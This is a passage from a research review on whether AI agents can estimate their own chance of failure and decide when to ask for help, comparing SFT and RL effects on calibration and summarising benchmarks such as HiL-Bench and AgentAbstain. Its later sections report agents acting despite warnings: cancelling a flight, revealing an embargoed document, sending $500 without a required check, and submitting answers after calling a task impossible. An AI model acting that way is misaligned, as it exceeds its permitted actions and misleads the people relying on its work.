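*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that SFT naturally produces calibrated confidence and that the usual RL methods and DPO make models overconfident.

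The argument is about what each objective rewards. Suppose a model gets 70% of a certain type of question right and can't tell which ones. Training asks it whether each answer is correct, and it gives "Yes" a probability of q. SFT uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, a proper scoring rule, so the average loss is lowest at q = 0.7. Under RL, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, its average reward is

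0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. RL therefore teaches the model to say "Yes" every time, with complete certainty. That is the best fixed verdict, but its probability no longer carries any information about the 30% of answers that are wrong. DPO has a related problem, because it rewards a widening gap between the preferred response and the rejected one, relative to the starting model, and has no target for the probability of either.

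Nakkiran and colleagues extend their argument about pretraining to SFT. The model must still be able to predict its own answers before writing one, and the test questions must also resemble the training data. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive RL, though they don't claim that RL must ruin it. When they compared three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only SFT were better calibrated than the version with both SFT and DPO.

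### What Xie and colleagues found

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO and DPO on seven benchmarks, including news classification, trivia and grade-school maths. Each method used the same questions and the same number of steps. On multiple-choice tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of the permitted labels. On open questions, it is a version of P(True), the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data included correct and incorrect answers for the model to judge. The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks.

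| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| RL (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved every measure, which is evidence against the idea that it can't teach self-evaluation. The evidence against RL is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO degraded confidence, but AUROC and ECE were both slightly better than before training. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. Qwen3-4B had also been through RL before they started, so the experiment shows that more RL didn't fix the model's poor confidence estimates, but not that RL caused them.

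The individual confidence values fit their theory better. When each model's trivia answers were sorted by confidence into ten equal groups, the fifth group after RL had an average confidence of 0.01 and was right 44% of the time, while the sixth had an average of 0.96 and was right 67% of the time. After SFT, the fifth and sixth groups had average confidences of 0.46 and 0.64 and were right 44% and 64% of the time.

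This matters when a model's confidence determines whether it asks for help. Xie and colleagues had the model search for background text on a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's search rate only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased it from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a designer could choose almost any search rate. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model searched on 58% of questions and got 95% of the improvement available from searching every time. SFT did much less to improve which questions the model searched on. The SFT model gained 8.3 points of accuracy at a search rate of 19%, while the original model gained 7.9 at 22%.

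SFT doesn't reliably improve confidence measures in other settings, though. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested them on text-generation tasks in 216 configurations, and after SFT they got worse in 112 and better in 104. The paper measures calibration by whether quality rises with confidence, which is closer to discrimination. One problem was that confidence partly reflected how similar an output was to the training data. An agent with that fault would be overconfident whenever its work resembled its training data.

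### How both studies can be right

Yang and colleagues' ordinary SFT taught only assessments, while Xie and colleagues' taught answers and assessments together, much like the mixed version that preserved ability in some of Yang and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues also trained on answers the model wrote itself. When they used the original written solutions to the grade-school maths problems instead, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

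How much a model forgets also depends on whose text it learns from. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and tested them on others. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38.5 points of accuracy on the other tasks after SFT on a larger model's answers to general-knowledge questions, but none after GRPO. SFT on the model's own answers also caused a lot of forgetting when they were all written before training. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and reached similar accuracy on the trained task. Chen and colleagues also tested whether RL's advantage came from GRPO's way of scoring attempts against their group or its penalty for drifting from the original model, and found that neither accounted for most of it.

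Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give a related explanation in *RL's Razor*. They found that forgetting grows with how far training moves the model's outputs on the new task, and that RL tends to find the solution closest to the original model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. Chen and colleagues found that forgetting didn't always grow with this shift in their experiments, but both groups agree that learning from the model's current outputs reduces forgetting.

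This probably explains why RL preserved the model's ability in Yang and colleagues' study, even though its labels, like SFT's, were made once, before any training. During RL, the current model wrote new reasons and decisions at every step, but the labels stayed fixed. They remained accurate because the model's ability barely changed.

Another weakness of the reasons that SFT copied is that the model or the teacher wrote them already knowing the label. They justify a verdict but don't show how to reach one, and at test time the model has to write a reason without knowing the answer. The loss also weights every token equally, so the few decision tokens get much less total weight than the long reason before them. Wang and colleagues found that CalibSFT's calibration was markedly worse without balanced weights for the parts of the output.

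The studies also measured different things. Yang and colleagues scored a yes-or-no decision made before answering, and Xie and colleagues scored a probability, which on open questions came after the answer. RL that rewards the right verdict pushes the model towards a firm decision, which improves its decisions but worsens its probabilities. The same model could therefore score best on one measure and worst on the other. Unlike RLCR, neither study's RL used a proper scoring rule, so neither shows that RL in general causes overconfidence.

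Yang and colleagues' sampling method may even have penalized calibration. They sampled each decision once at a temperature of 1, so the model chose each option in proportion to the probability it gave that option. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a group of questions and gives "self-solve" a probability of 0.7 on all of them. It will choose "self-solve" at the right rate, but its decisions will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A model that always chose "self-solve" would be right 70% of the time with no better self-knowledge. Qwen3-4B's results after SFT resemble the first model's, with nearly the right rate but many wrong choices. Some of RL's advantage may therefore come from making the model more decisive rather than improving its self-knowledge.

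That doesn't explain why Xie and colleagues' SFT also beat RL on AUROC, which depends only on ranking, but the need for a warm-up might. On most benchmarks, their starting model's confidence was close to 1 for the large majority of answers. If the model outputs "Yes" with probability 0.999, all eight attempts in a GRPO group will agree 99.2% of the time, and the model learns nothing from a group that agrees. Xie and colleagues don't describe a step for finding questions on which the attempts disagree, so their RL may have had little chance to improve the model's self-evaluation.

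### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would train several copies of one model on the same questions, changing one thing at a time. The first would get SFT on reasons and labels fixed before training, as in Yang and colleagues' study. The second would write new reasons and decisions at the start of each pass and train only on those whose decision matched the original label. The third would do the same, but with labels from new attempts at the questions. Two more would get RL, one with a reward of +1 or −1 and the other with a Brier reward. All the SFT copies would also train on ordinary tasks, so that a loss of ability didn't determine the result.

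If the second copy matched RL, the old text would be the cause, and SFT could still be used with different data. If only the third copy matched RL, the labels would be the cause. If neither did, the most likely cause would be the loss itself, and comparing the two RL copies would show how much depends on the reward.

The experiment should measure the probability each copy gives to "self-solve", averaged over several written reasons, and the decisions each copy makes at a threshold tuned on separate questions. If the difference between SFT and RL disappeared under these measurements, it would have come from drawing decisions at random. The experiment should also test the copies on tasks outside the training data, because Xie and colleagues checked accuracy only on benchmarks they had trained on, and forgetting would show up on other tasks.

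Existing results are evidence against the broadest claim, that SFT can't teach a model to evaluate itself. They do support avoiding SFT on bare labels, at least for small models that must keep solving problems with the same weights. I suspect that fresh text would prevent most of the loss in problem-solving ability but close only part of the gap in judgement, because RL still produced better judgement than the versions of SFT that lost almost no ability.

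## Do current agents know when they will fail?

Most of the training methods so far were tested on small open models. Researchers also disagree about how much usable self-knowledge leading agents already have, and what stops them from asking for help. An agent may make a bad estimate, expecting to succeed when it won't, or a bad decision, carrying on despite good reason to expect failure. Better calibration would fix only the bad estimates.

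### Estimates before, during and after the work

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard changes to real code bases. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. Before the attempt, this copy could read the task and the code. During the attempt, it saw the first quarter, half or three quarters of the run. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch, and in one version they prompted it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

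The table gives the results before and after the work. The percentage beside each model is its true success rate.

| Model | When it estimated | Average prediction | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
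| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Every average is far too high. Predicting the model's true success rate for every task would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, better than any score in the table. So a designer who knew only the agent's past success rate would have given better probabilities than the agent did.

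The AUROC figures matter more for asking for help, because recalibration can't improve a poor ranking. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before starting than after seeing the patch, although they had less information, but with 100 tasks this difference could easily be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one browser task, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work, because the fix depended on a setting whose exact name it didn't know. After reading a tidy patch, the model gave 82%, but the patch failed.

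Estimates during the work were hardly more useful. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. But it fell slightly more on successful runs than on failed ones, so an agent that called for help when its estimate dropped would have interrupted plenty of work that was going well. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

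The copies that gave the estimates could read files but not run code, whereas an agent that can run tests as it works has better evidence. *Agentic Uncertainty* therefore shows more about how well models judge work by reading it than about how well a working agent could judge itself.

### When looking for bugs only lowers the number

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence in all three models, but for different reasons. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that didn't. This brought the average closer to 35% but left the order of the patches almost unchanged, so it doesn't help anyone choose which to send to an engineer. Simple arithmetic can make the same correction. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from past scores to past outcomes, to the ordinary estimates. This cut the calibration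 error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt.

(With an AUROC of 0.58, most of the corrected estimates must be close to the average, like model A's in the earlier example.)

For the other two models, the prompt may have added information about which patches would fail. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The difference between failing and working patches isn't statistically significant for either model, and Gemini had only 22 successes to compare. The extra scrutiny costs $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. Comparing it with ordinary estimates after recalibration would help a designer decide whether to pay for it, because a drop in average confidence alone says little about whether the prompt added information.

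### Newer models and easier tests

Those success rates are out of date. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a revised version of the benchmark, Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2%. At that level, a model that predicted a 77% success rate would be underconfident by more than 20 points. Failures are also so rare that the benchmark can hardly test whether a model can predict them.

Overconfidence therefore depends on the test as well as the model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. In one set, the models guessed a person's age at death and said how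 likely the guess was to be correct to within a given number of years. On the hardest of these questions, average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it can occur without any special bias. If confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. SWE-bench Pro was a hard test for the models of early 2026, so some of the gap that Kaddour and colleagues measured probably comes from the choice of tasks. Their low AUROC figures are harder to explain this way.

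*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a more recent study, looks consistent with the effect. Agents rebuilt programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then guessed their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average, and their guesses had little relation to their results. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points.

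Opus 5's work averaged 96.8% in this experiment, so almost any guess in the 80s was too low. Such low guesses don't show that it had become modest. On PHP's source code, the one program that both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol handled very badly, both guessed around 70, but the real scores were 7 and 14.5. Both detected that something had gone wrong but not how badly. An agent that overrates its work this much is unlikely to ask for help. These guesses rate quality on a scale, not the probability of success, and they come from a small preliminary study.

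### Which task or which attempt?

An agent can rank its steps well without insight into how its current attempt is going. It may know which tasks are hard, or its confidence may change with the length of the run. Hathidara separated these possibilities in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026). He used RL to train the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at every step, with a Brier reward based on the outcome of the whole task.

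Training improved the model's ability to predict its own failures, though by less than the raw scores suggest. On recorded runs from three simulated environments, training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a predictor that used only step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86 and beat the trained model in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained model's AUROC was still 0.63–0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

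The live tests are more informative because the agent made several attempts at each household task. Training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a model trained only to write its confidence in the right format. Most of the gain came from recognizing at the first step which tasks the agent would fail. Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task was harder.

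That is enough to hand over a whole task at the start, but an agent halfway through a bug fix needs to know whether that particular fix is going wrong.

### Contracts that cost money to fail

Poor estimates would matter less if agents ignored them when deciding. In December 2025, Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested whether they do in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models paid work. Each contract was a Python problem that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It saw nine contracts in a row and the results of those it had accepted.

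Every model could solve the same half of the problems, and no model could solve any of the rest. A model would therefore earn nothing on average by accepting every contract or by declining every contract. A model with perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract.

The models' decisions mostly followed their confidence estimates. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them, and let the threshold depend on how much money the model had made so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. They were also above 0.5, the confidence at which a contract breaks even on average, so the models were risk-averse. This caution partly offset their inflated estimates, but the estimates were high enough that many models still accepted contracts they should have declined.

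This is the best evidence that estimates are the problem, though it has two weaknesses. The models wrote the estimate and then the decision on the same line, which makes it easy for the decision to agree with the estimate. The test for rationality is also lenient, since a model that accepted only at 95% confidence would pass as a rational but extremely cautious contractor. The result shows that the models applied their estimates consistently, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen well with better ones.

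### What experience of failure changed

Some models learned to decline contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

Even the models that improved remained overconfident. By the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of success was still above 50%, although about half of the contracts it had already accepted could be expected to fail. The models that improved became only slightly better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones, and changed most in how readily they accepted contracts.

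It may seem odd that profit can rise without better discrimination. Suppose a model that has been accepting everything starts to accept only the half it feels surest about, and 70% of those are solvable. It now earns

0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20

per contract instead of nothing. The information was already in its estimates, and the model had been setting its threshold too low to use it. If the estimates had contained no information, accepting fewer contracts would have made no difference. A designer could get the same improvement by raising the threshold, without waiting for the model to lose money.

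The experiment also can't show whether a model knows its own limits or only the limits of language models in general. Every model could solve half of the problems and none could solve the other half, so a model could predict its own results just by knowing which problems are hard for language models. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the problem before giving its estimate.

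In a separate experiment on SWE-bench Verified, ten models were allowed to reason. After every command, they estimated their chance of fixing a real bug. The reasoning models did no better than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on bugs they went on to fix, but it also rose slowly on bugs they failed to fix. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the first step at distinguishing the bugs they would fix from those they wouldn't, and all four were from OpenAI.

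In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence as the work went on. Besides the differences in models and tasks, the Sonnet models were judging their own work in progress, while the Opus estimates came from a fresh copy whose prompt asked about signs of confusion. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it, which would fit these results. The paper found that three ways of prompting agents for confidence all gave figures above the success rate. It recommends using such figures for ranking, and recalibrating them before treating them as probabilities.

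### Gaps that no ability can fill

The failures discussed so far were mostly due to the model not being good enough. An agent can also fail because nobody has told it what it needs to know. If a request says to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database but doesn't say how quick, a stronger model wouldn't help, because only the person who made the request can say what they meant.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, published by Scale AI in April 2026, tests whether agents notice such gaps. It has 300 tasks, half coding and half database queries, each with three to five "blockers" added. A blocker is a missing detail, an ambiguous request or a contradiction that the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing. Many become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it could only read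 the task.

The agent can ask a simulated human questions. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the missing detail if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

Ask-F1 measures how well the agent asks. Recall is the share of blockers it asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

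Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and finds four of five blockers, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with every detail supplied and then when it had to ask.

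| Task and model | All details given | Must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Coding: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
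| Coding: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Coding: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Under the one-step rule, asking for help would be worthwhile here with almost any reasonable penalty for asking, because the designers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without help, and most become solvable once models have the missing details.

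The fall in success exaggerates how often the models miss gaps, because a task succeeds only if every blocker is resolved. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61.2% of the blockers in database tasks, which have about four each. If it found each one independently at that rate, it would find all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks, which is close to the 39.3% it actually solved. An agent can therefore notice three in five gaps and still deliver a wrong result most of the time.

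### Different ways of not asking

The model families failed differently. The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, and more than half of those questions were on target, but the models seldom detected that anything was missing. In one example, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but searched for any badge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to get an answer, but only 2.7 per coding task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five per task in both settings. Its database questions were well aimed, but only about a quarter of its coding questions targeted a blocker.

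Claude was also the only model that said outright that a task was impossible, but it sometimes submitted an answer anyway. That looks like a bad decision rather than a bad estimate, since it had already written down the reason to stop. It is hard to tell how common this is, because the paper's rate of 45% for database tasks without access to the human is a share of only 20 failures in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up, and a language model classified the failures.

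Ability can't fill these gaps, so a good estimate of ability won't reveal them. An agent might rightly think that it can write any database query and still not notice that "quick" has no definition. The coding results suggest that ability can even make agents less likely to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* proposes that models know so much about normal engineering practice that they fill a gap with a sensible default and carry on.

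### Training a model to ask

The same team used RL to train Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 reward for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, so asking a question raises the expected reward if its chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. The penalty is small given that questions take up a person's time, but it gives the model a reason to try asking.

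They trained on 120 tasks of one kind and tested on 30 others. Recall, precision and the share of tasks solved all improved. The team concludes from the transfer between coding and databases mentioned earlier that the model learned to recognize uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning tricks for one kind of task.

The transfer is evidence against narrow tricks, but a model that had only learned to assume something is missing would transfer equally well, because every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers. The penalty for irrelevant questions discourages blind guessing, but no task tests whether the trained model can refrain from asking when its instructions are complete. The reward also depends on a list of blockers that human annotators wrote and checked, which an ordinary bug report doesn't include.

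Newer models do much better on this benchmark. The *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard had these scores in early December 2026. They apparently measure success in at least one of three attempts, across both kinds of task.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% |
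| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

The leaderboard isn't fully comparable with the paper, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a combined score of 24% and GPT-5.5 a score of 29%. On the leaderboard alone, the best score has doubled since Opus 4.6, although GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so some newer models may have been trained on them or on similar ones.

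An engineer who delegates a job usually gets one attempt, but the 77.3% score counts success over three. If the three attempts at a task are independent, the average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 39%. The ranking also omits precision, the share of a model's questions that are on target, so it doesn't show whether the leading models ask the right questions or just many more of them. The latest version of the paper does report precision for GPT-5.5. The model found 53% of blockers, and 53% of its questions were on target. It improved on GPT-5.4 by finding more blockers with no loss of precision.

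### Seeing the problem and acting anyway

A fairer test would include tasks that the agent should complete without refusing or asking for help. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is such a test, with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The two tasks differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores 0, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

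Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and correctly held back on 59.1% of the others. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting.

What the agent had to notice made a large difference. The table groups the eight kinds of problem by type.

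| Reason not to act | Average score on pairs |
|---|---|
| Tools missing or broken | 61% |
| Consequences out of proportion | 46% |
| Information missing, ambiguous or conflicting | 40% |
| Instructions that contradict each other | 33% |

Agents were therefore better at noticing when they lacked the means to do a task than when they lacked the facts. This makes sense because an agent gets an error when a tool is broken but no signal when a detail is missing. Similarly, Xuan and colleagues found that using code lowered overconfidence and using search raised it. The two abilities differ, so a good score at recognizing one kind of limit is weak evidence that an agent will recognize the other.

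Models that were good at completing tasks weren't reliably good at holding back. When a model succeeded on one half of a pair, it was if anything slightly less likely to succeed on the other half. The risk of lasting damage made little difference. Models held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending money or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for a report. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

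Liu and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence on whether bad estimates or bad decisions cause these failures. Some problems appeared only during the work, in a tool's output. When agents wrongly went ahead in these cases, the warning was already in their context 74% of the time. An agent can have text in its context without understanding it, so not all of these were bad decisions. But some agents plainly did understand the warning. GPT-5.4 read out a label saying that a document was confidential and under embargo, then produced its contents. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was unavailable and sent $500 anyway.

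The newest models in that study date from spring 2026, before most of the gains on the leaderboard. Whether the tested models know they will fail seems to depend on the kind of failure. When success depends on their own ability, they overestimate it and act on that estimate. When the problem is in the request or the data, many don't notice it, and some notice it but continue anyway. A more accurate probability of success would do little for agents that continue after writing down why they should stop.

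## Does knowing the risk of failure tell an agent when to ask?

Suppose an agent knows its exact chances of success. In state A, it succeeds with probability 0.30 alone and 0.35 with help. In state B, it succeeds with probability 0.60 alone and 0.90 with help. Asking for help carries a penalty of 0.10 in both states. Help adds 0.05 in A, which is less than the penalty, and 0.30 in B, which is more, so the agent should ask only in B. A confidence threshold can't produce this choice because the agent is less confident in A, so any threshold that makes it ask in B also makes it ask in A.

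| Rule | Earned in A | Earned in B | Average, if A and B are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.450 |
| Ask below 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.425 |
| Ask below 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| Ask when help adds more than it costs | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.550 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the agent would do better never to ask, even though its confidence is perfect. Researchers therefore disagree about whether good confidence estimates, if someone could produce them, would be enough to decide when to ask. The agent could instead estimate how help would change the outcome, which also requires knowing something about the helper.

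### When a threshold is enough

Shaikh argues for using confidence to decide when to ask for help. He assumes that the stronger model's chance of success doesn't depend on what the weaker model has done so far, and that signs of trouble at different steps are independent given the outcome. Under these assumptions, he proves that the best policy at each step is to ask for help when confidence falls below a threshold, which can change as the work goes on. He also ran a preliminary test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one partway through an answer. With the same amount of compute, this did better than deciding after checking the finished answer. The test used a constant threshold, so it provides little evidence about the best time to ask.

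States A and B violate his first assumption, because the helper succeeds 35% of the time in one and 90% in the other. *LEASH* (2026), a method that switches a computer-use agent to a stronger model when uncertainty is high, acknowledges the same weakness. Its score estimates the risk of failure rather than the benefit of switching, so the method may fail on tasks where both models perform poorly.

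An agent's risk of failure can also be high when it is too late for help to do much good. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that handing over is most useful before the agent commits itself, and may become less useful as side effects build up. An agent that has already deleted the wrong files may be almost certain to fail, but by then an engineer may not be able to recover much.

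### Three reasons for a failed bug fix

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) divides the failures of coding agents by cause. The issue may be too hard for most models, the model may be weak, or this particular attempt may have gone wrong. The agent should stop or ask a person if the issue is too hard, switch to a stronger model if the model is weak, and try again if the attempt went wrong. A probability of failure doesn't distinguish between these causes.

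Text classifiers trained to predict failure from the first 20 steps of runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified had an AUROC of about 0.62. The share of 16 other models that had failed the same issue, which uses no information from the run, reached 0.92. Adding a classifier's prediction to that share and the model's overall ability did not measurably improve the result. Of the 994 failures, 448 were on issues that none of the seven models solved. Confidence should be lowest on these issues, but switching to another of the seven models would not have helped.

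The classifiers were simple and weren't given the description of the issue, so a better monitor might get more information from the run. At least for older models, the outcome depended partly on the run itself. When two Llama models attempted the same issues repeatedly, differences between runs accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. In many of those failures, the agent needed another attempt more than it needed a helper.

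### Trying every correction at every step

A record of an agent that asked for help doesn't show what would have happened if it had asked earlier, or not at all. To find out, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, had two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, each attempt 932 tasks, which involved writing code for simulated apps (AppWorld), household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). For each of the 1,864 runs, they went back to every step except the last, applied each of four corrections separately, and let the agent finish. Their "stepwise outcome table" holds about 82,000 continuations, covering about eleven steps per run.

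The four corrections all add a message to the agent's context:

- Reflection, in which the agent's own model compares its progress with the goal.
- Critic feedback, in which a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and proposes a better next step, or stays silent if it finds no fault.
- Memory-based guidance, in which the agent's own model reads the run next to a note on how it has failed at other tasks, then writes a diagnosis and the next actions.
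- Stronger-model assistance, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the next action and the agent carries it out.

Only the last of the four uses an outside model, so most of the table is evidence about self-correction. But a designer still has to work out at which steps the correction would change the result for all four.

The researchers computed 14 measures of uncertainty at every step from the agent's token probabilities, including perplexity and P(True), the model's judgement of whether its work is right. On AppWorld, a classifier that used all 14 measures separated failing runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

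The same measures were poor at ranking the steps of a failed run by how much a correction would help. For memory-based guidance, the best measure, P(True), had a median rank correlation of only 0.15. P(True) was also among the weakest detectors of failure. On Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, so runs it scored as more doubtful were slightly more likely to succeed. But it was the most consistent measure for locating the steps where a correction helped, and it did better than chance for all four corrections on both agents. Across the 14 measures, detecting failures well and locating these steps well were unrelated on Gemma (a correlation of −0.12) and negatively correlated on Qwen (−0.41). The measure that best predicts failure may therefore be a poor guide to when an agent should ask for help.

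The best step also depended on the kind of correction. Results for the four kinds correlated moderately on which runs were worth rescuing (0.17 to 0.66), but only weakly on how the steps within a run ranked (0.02 to 0.19). Finding the mistake didn't identify the best step either. In runs that a correction could rescue, the first step that a judge marked as wrong was usually in the last third, while the most helpful steps were in the middle.

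### Corrections that spoil good runs

Correcting a run that would have succeeded can't improve it but can ruin it. When Li and colleagues corrected successful AppWorld runs at a random step, every correction lowered the average score, by up to 0.14 on Gemma and 0.32 on Qwen.

Vasudev and colleagues give a formula for the balance. Let f be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that an intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

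fr − (1 − f)d,

which is positive only when f is above d/(r + d). In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld with the small model Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interventions could pay only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the interventions did help slightly. On HotpotQA, where the agents mostly succeeded, intervening in only the runs that would fail would have added just 4 to 8 points.

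The critic's interventions were crude: it either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent that it was likely to fail. An engineer who answers a question should rescue more runs and spoil fewer, but the formula still applies, and a trial of 50 tasks is an easy way to estimate its terms.

### A monitor trained on what a correction changes

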